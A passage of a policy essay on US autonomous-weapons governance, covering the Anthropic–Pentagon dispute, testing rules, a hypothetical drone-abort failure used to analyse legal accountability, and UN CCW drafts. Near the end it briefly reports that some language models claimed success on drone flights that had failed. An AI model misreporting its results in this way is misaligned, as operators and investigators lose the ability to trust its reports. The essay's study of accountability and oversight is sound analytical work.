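The new command could also weaken a check on combatant commanders. Under the 2023 directive, they must use a weapon in keeping with its testing and its operators' training, which are mostly the responsibility of other organisations. The exception is Special Operations Command, which develops some of its own equipment. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" too. If these include developing weapons, one commander could be responsible for fielding drones quickly, certifying their operators and using them in war. The command's approved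 mission is to build uncrewed forces rapidly and cheaply. The mission statement does not mention testing, but it is only one sentence long and omits many details.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The push for speed led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop either restriction.

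Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. The company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in weapons operating without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out.

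Each side had a point about predictability. A weapon can comply with the law on paper and still do something its operator did not expect, so being lawful does not make it reliable enough. But if a model's maker could restrict or withdraw it during a war, operators would have one more thing they could not predict.

They may also have been arguing about different weapons. Amodei meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also covers one that attacks unless a supervisor vetoes it, and Anthropic's restriction might not have applied to such a weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap.

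When Anthropic refused to concede, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that might let an adversary sabotage US systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

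The June memorandum then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes it as an attempt to prevent another such dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

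The rule on changes is useful to operators. If a company altered a model overnight, a drone could respond differently to the same order the next morning. Under the memorandum, the government would know about the change, but it would not be required to tell the crews. The approval step could also delay fixing a dangerous fault.

The dispute was partly about who knows enough to judge whether a model is fit for a weapon. In a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the United States depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and has tested it far more than any customer could, but its own research showed that good behaviour in conversation did not carry over well to agents that use tools. The company therefore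 had evidence for caution, but could not say how Claude would respond to an abort order in a particular drone.

The Pentagon knows the missions, the enemy's methods and the machine that would carry the model, but it could learn how the model and machine behave together only by testing them. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has all the knowledge an operator needs, and a contract that settles who decides does not provide it. To provide it, Anthropic would have to disclose what it knows about the model's weaknesses, and the Pentagon would have to test the whole weapon and share the failures with Anthropic and with crews.

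The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Predictability is not on the list, so an agency could satisfy every definition with a system whose operators can always intervene but don't know how it will respond.

### Whether to put the requirement in law

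A Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill also calls for human judgment but does not specify what that would involve. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would cover software that helps people choose targets, but not how a weapon responds after launch.

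The main argument for a statute is that the executive branch can rewrite a directive at any time. Trump ordered a new one with a 90-day deadline, and a deputy secretary can already waive the senior review. The cuts to the test office strengthen the argument, because officials justified them by pointing to functions the law did not require. If the law had required retesting after software updates, Hegseth would have found it harder to call the staff who oversee it non-essential.

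Opponents of a statute can object that the technology changes faster than the law, which is a good reason to keep technical methods out of a statute but a weaker reason to have no statute. A statute written around state transition matrices could be useless for a language-model agent, which has no fixed list of states. But Congress passes a defence act every year and could amend the rules as often as the memorandum requires the Pentagon to review its own.

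An enemy who learned how a weapon responds to an abort or a lost link could exploit it, so the details cannot all be public. Classified reports to the defence committees would reduce that risk, but outside engineers could not check them. Mandatory incident reports could also lead programme managers to avoid difficult tests or, as Wood feared, to hide failures.

If a missile defence system needs an urgent correction, troops may die while testers repeat their trials. A statute could allow a waiver in such cases, provided that the Pentagon told Congress promptly and finished the tests afterwards.

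A narrow law would avoid most of these objections. It could require a sample of ordinary operators to show that they know what each order will do before a new software version reaches the field. It could also give someone outside the programme the power to stop the release if the operators can't. In 2006, the Army's independent evaluator could not delay Patriot over faulty training.

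## Who answers when a weapon responds unexpectedly

Suppose a drone is diving at a radar mounted on a truck. Eight seconds before impact, a bus pulls in beside the truck, and the operator, watching on live video, orders an abort. According to the operator's manual, the drone can abort until five seconds before impact. But a software update three weeks earlier moved that cutoff to ten seconds, because drones that pulled out of a dive late sometimes broke up in the air. The drone continues its dive, destroys the radar and kills eleven people on the bus.

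The operator, the commander, the test authority, the purchasing office, the developer and the state all had some part in this. Most of the law that applies to them depends on what a person intended, knew or should have known, and hardly anyone knew about the ten seconds. Critics of autonomous weapons call it an accountability gap when nobody can properly answer for the deaths.

### The operator and the commander

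War crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, covers intentionally attacking civilians and launching an attack knowing it will do them clearly excessive harm. This operator aimed at a radar and tried to stop once the bus appeared. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard, recklessness, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. An operator who attacked next to a busy bus stop, knowing that late aborts often fail, might be reckless, but one who relied on an official manual would not be.

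Not knowing how a weapon will respond can also keep an operator from intervening. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the manual had put the point of no return at ten seconds when it was actually five, an operator who saw the bus at eight might have thought it was too late to abort and not tried. A court would probably accept that as an honest mistake.

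Under the Rome Statute's rule of command responsibility, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule is the strictest on ignorance, which is no defence if a competent commander would have known. It does not apply in the example because it covers only crimes that subordinates commit. The operator committed no crime, and a drone is not capable of committing one.

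The commander is still responsible for the decision to use the drone. Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and the United States, which never joined the Protocol, accepts a similar duty. If headquarters had received notice of the update and failed to pass it on, the commander would look negligent. Negligence is rarely enough for a war crime, but armed forces can punish it under their own law. American military law, for example, covers dereliction of duty through neglect. A commander can also lose the post without being charged, as the captain of the Gettysburg did.

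### Testers, purchasers and the developer

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty falls on the state, and the Protocol sets no penalty for a tester who gets the answer wrong. The ICRC's 1987 commentary bases the determination on the weapon's normal use, as anticipated at the time of the review. Reviewers who had tested aborts only at 20 and 30 seconds before impact might therefore approve the drone in good faith, although they should probably have expected operators to abort with less than 20 seconds left.

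In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of this year's talks in Geneva, Ukraine's delegate points out that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure, while some countries outside it have effective ones. Delegates disagreed about when updates need a new review. Britain wanted one for any modification with a "material" impact on how a weapon selects and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. Under that standard, an engineer might well consider five extra seconds immaterial, and the change would then not get a new review.

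EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes networks in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a separate weapon attacks. The combination changes with circumstances, so it may not be possible to say in advance which one will make up the weapon, and reviewers may not know what to review.

Purchasing officials decide which behaviour the contract specifies. An office that never asked how late an operator can abort an attack may have done its job badly, but victims would have little chance of suing it successfully. In the United States, the law that lets people sue the federal government excludes claims based on policy judgments, claims arising from combat activities in wartime and claims arising abroad.

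What the purchaser knew matters more for the developer. Under ordinary American product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a foreseeable risk it did not know about if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced that risk. Military contractors have a special defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash in 1983. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

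If the purchasing office approved the ten-second limit, the drone's developer would probably have this defence. The defence would be much weaker if the office left the limit to the developer's engineers, so the company can be easier to sue when the purchaser does not know about the limit. The company benefits, however, from not knowing about the limit itself. This developer knew about the ten seconds and had to give a warning, but a developer that had never tested late aborts would have had nothing to warn about. The court included the warning condition so that companies would not gain by hiding risks, but the condition gives them little reason to look for risks.

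Foreign victims of combat have had little success in American courts. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

### What the state owes

A country is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001 without any general requirement of fault. The families of the bus passengers would therefore not have to identify a guilty individual.

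The families would still have to show that the state broke a rule, and killing civilians is not always a breach. The state could argue that the radar was a lawful target, that no bus was in sight at launch and that the operator did everything possible. The families' best reply would be that the state sent a crew into combat with a wrong manual when correcting it was feasible. That argument seems strong if anyone in the armed forces had received notice of the update, but it would be much weaker if the abort had failed because of an undiscovered fault.

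Even a clear case can take years to resolve. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. In 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

### Whether there is a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can be responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. Nobody meets that condition for a machine that keeps learning, he argued, because neither its maker nor its user can predict its behaviour, even in principle.

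In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that programmers are not to blame if they warned that the weapon might act unpredictably, and that blaming commanders is unfair if they could not control it. He also argues that punishing the machine makes no sense. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical, because a just war requires somebody to bear responsibility for the deaths.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argued that operators and commanders would usually escape criminal liability unless they meant to do harm, and that immunity and cost would defeat most civil claims. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, likewise says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

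The bus case differs somewhat from what Matthias had in mind, because the drone followed a fixed rule and the engineer who wrote the update could have predicted its response to the second. Somebody knew what the operator needed to know and did not pass it on, which is a failure of organisation. Matthias's argument would apply more strongly to a drone run by a language model that failed to follow the order for no reason anyone could find.

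A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable has made a choice. Michael Schmitt (2013), a scholar of the law of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that a person can be responsible for an attack without controlling that engagement. His argument is persuasive when the commander has reason to doubt the weapon. But no commander can personally check every update to every weapon, and relying on an official manual is not reckless. If the manual is wrong, punishing the commander would mean punishing them for someone else's mistake.

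Other defenders of the present law reply that the state is responsible whatever happens, and that the real gap is in enforcement. This argument has considerable merit. Ordinary bombs also malfunction and kill civilians, often without consequences for anyone, and investigators punished nobody for the Patriot shootdowns although they knew who had been on duty. More willing prosecutors and courts would help where someone broke the law. In the bus case, though, even a willing prosecutor would struggle to find a war crime. Criminal law leaves many deadly accidents to discipline and compensation, which is defensible if those work, but they mostly don't work for a foreign family suing over a death in combat.

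### The moral crumple zone

The wrong person may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. All 228 people aboard died. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that blaming them obscures how automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when flying was especially difficult.

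The bus case could be treated the same way. The operator gave the abort order two seconds after the new limit but three seconds before the only limit they had ever seen. An official summary could truthfully report that the order came after the point of no return, and most readers would conclude that the operator had been slow.

The pattern Elish describes does not prove that a particular operator is blameless. An operator who had read about the update and forgotten it would share the fault. Investigators need to find out what the operator knew about the limit before they decide whether the order was late.

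### When the AI only advised people

Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how hard that can be, though both involved AI that advised people rather than autonomous weapons.

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials cited in the press blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if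 any, Claude had played in the strike.

Each explanation would implicate different people. Outdated intelligence would implicate whoever maintained the target files, and ignored warnings would implicate the officers who received them. Over-reliance on AI could be the fault of the staff who used Maven or of the commanders who set the pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people were presumably working at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The Pentagon's findings could answer some of these questions, but it had not released them by 26 November.

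In September, CNN reported on false AI-generated intelligence about a Chinese ship. To find the cause of such an error, an investigator needs to know what the software received, what it produced and who passed the result on. A false statement looks the same whether the software invented it or copied it from a bad source, and only a saved copy of the inputs can show which happened.

When AI only advises, somebody has to act on the advice, and investigators can ask that person what they saw and believed. In the bus case, the operator could explain why they ordered the abort but not why the drone carried on.

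### What the UN drafts require

Since 2024, a group of government experts in Geneva has been drafting possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what the system can do and sets out elements for a future agreement, but leaves open whether that agreement should be binding.

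An earlier version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how such rules might apply to the bus case:

| Rule in the December 2025 draft | The bus case |
|---|---|
| Do not use a weapon whose effects in an attack you cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Arguable, since the developer could foresee the failed abort but the crew could not |
| Ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person | Met, because engineers made the change |
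| Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or that it can destroy or disable itself | Probably met, since the drone obeys earlier aborts |
| Review modifications that significantly affect how the weapon attacks, or its expected effects | Depends on whether five seconds is significant |
| Train operators in the weapon's capabilities and limits | Not met, because the manual was wrong |

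Only the rule on unforeseeable effects is a prohibition, while the others set out what states "should" do. The "and/or" in the rule on deactivation is a large loophole, because a drone that nobody can recall would comply if it destroyed itself when its time ran out. The draft discussed in September also called for an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

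The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that the summer draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegates argued about how predictable weapons had to be, and Australia and others wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". They might also have asked who must be able to predict a weapon's behaviour, since the developer in the bus case could predict the drone's behaviour perfectly.

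A small change on 3 September weakened the text on this point. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the revised text would have states ensure only that the capabilities and limits "can be understood". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that he used the same wording when he presented the adopted report the following week. Under the new wording, a state might comply by filing an accurate notice about the ten seconds, even if no operator ever read it. The text on training could partly make up for this if states took it seriously.

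### What states decided in November

The September report disappointed many supporters of a treaty. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Diplomats told Le Poidevin (2026) that the United States and Russia had both proposed late changes and deletions (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

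At the convention's review conference on 21 November, states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", JURIST reports.

The United States holds that existing law already governs these weapons and prefers something closer to guidelines. Its position had hardened over the six months before September, a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin, and it had formally approached at least six countries for support. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). American delegates have also argued that the law of war does not itself require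 human control. Britain agreed in 2025 but replied that people need that control to comply with the law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Turkey joined the consensus on the report but said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control.

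Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating one. The ICRC wants any treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The draft the ICRC reviewed in August contained neither rule.

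Because a protocol requires consensus, the United States or Russia could block one in 2028, and it would bind only the states that joined it. For the bus case, what the text requires matters more than whether it is a treaty or a set of guidelines. A binding duty to make weapons understandable would not have helped that operator, but even a voluntary rule that crews must know how a weapon responds to an order to stop might have helped if the army followed it.

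### Logs and investigators

Some remedies do not have to wait for the negotiations in Geneva. An event log could record when the operator sent the order, when the drone received it, which software version was running and what the screen showed. The drone and the ground station would need synchronized clocks. If their clocks differed by four seconds, an abort sent eight seconds before impact could be logged as sent either four or twelve seconds before impact. The operator would seem to have been late, even by the old manual, if the log showed four seconds, while the drone would seem to have malfunctioned if it showed twelve.

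The log also has to survive. A drone that explodes destroys any log it carries, so it would have to transmit its record during the flight, and jamming could interrupt the transmission in the last seconds. Armies would also need to check the recorders as carefully as the weapons, since the Patriot battalion's recorders were out of order in 2003.

At the Geneva talks, Britain's delegate said that "traceable" usually means being able to reconstruct a system's history, data and decision logic, and suggested referring simply to explainability. That change would leave an investigator worse off, because software can produce a plausible but false explanation of an event. Some language models, for example, reported success on drone flights that had failed.

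Someone with no stake in the answer then has to read the log. The December draft called for states to have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", and Ukraine said the duty was not exclusively an internal matter. The chair instead shortened the paragraph to avoid "interfering in internal matters". An internal inquiry can be independent if its members do not report to the unit, the purchasing office or the test authority, and can compel the developer to hand over its records.

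An independent inquiry could still either assign blame or leave it aside. Civil aviation investigators look only for causes, which makes witnesses more willing to admit mistakes. The engineer who changed the limit might speak openly to such an inquiry and say nothing to a prosecutor. But the families also want to know who was responsible. The US Air Force deals with this by running a confidential safety investigation and a separate one whose report it can publish. Other armed forces could do the same for autonomous weapons.

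Incident reporting could reveal the problem before anybody dies. Suppose three other drones had ignored late aborts in the three weeks after the update and hit their intended targets, with no civilians nearby. Crews would have little reason to report a successful strike, and a rule limited to possible violations of the law would not cover any of these strikes. Crews should therefore report every response they did not expect, including harmless ones.

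### A signature for the abort response

An army could also name one official to certify how each software version of the weapon responds to an abort. US policy has the heads of the services certify that crews have been trained, but does not require anyone to certify how the weapon responds. For the drone in the example, the certificate would have to state the latest moment an abort works, how many times testers had tried it, and which conditions they had not tested. The official would have had to change "five seconds" to "ten" and sign the new certificate before the update was released.

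Requiring an official to sign off on each release would make it harder for everyone to plead ignorance, because finding out how the weapon responds to intervention would be one person's job. It could also create a new moral crumple zone, where someone takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. An official with two assistants and an update every fortnight would soon be signing whatever the developer sent. The official would need the power to stop a release, and access to the test results and the code. They should answer for signing without good evidence, but not for every fault, since even thorough testing misses some.

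None of this would compensate the families. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes making states liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. To be certain of covering the bus passengers, the rule would also have to include accidents in which the state broke no law. Such a rule would also give a government a financial reason to find out how its weapons respond. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of using the weapons, and states that resist even a binding duty of human control are unlikely to agree to pay.
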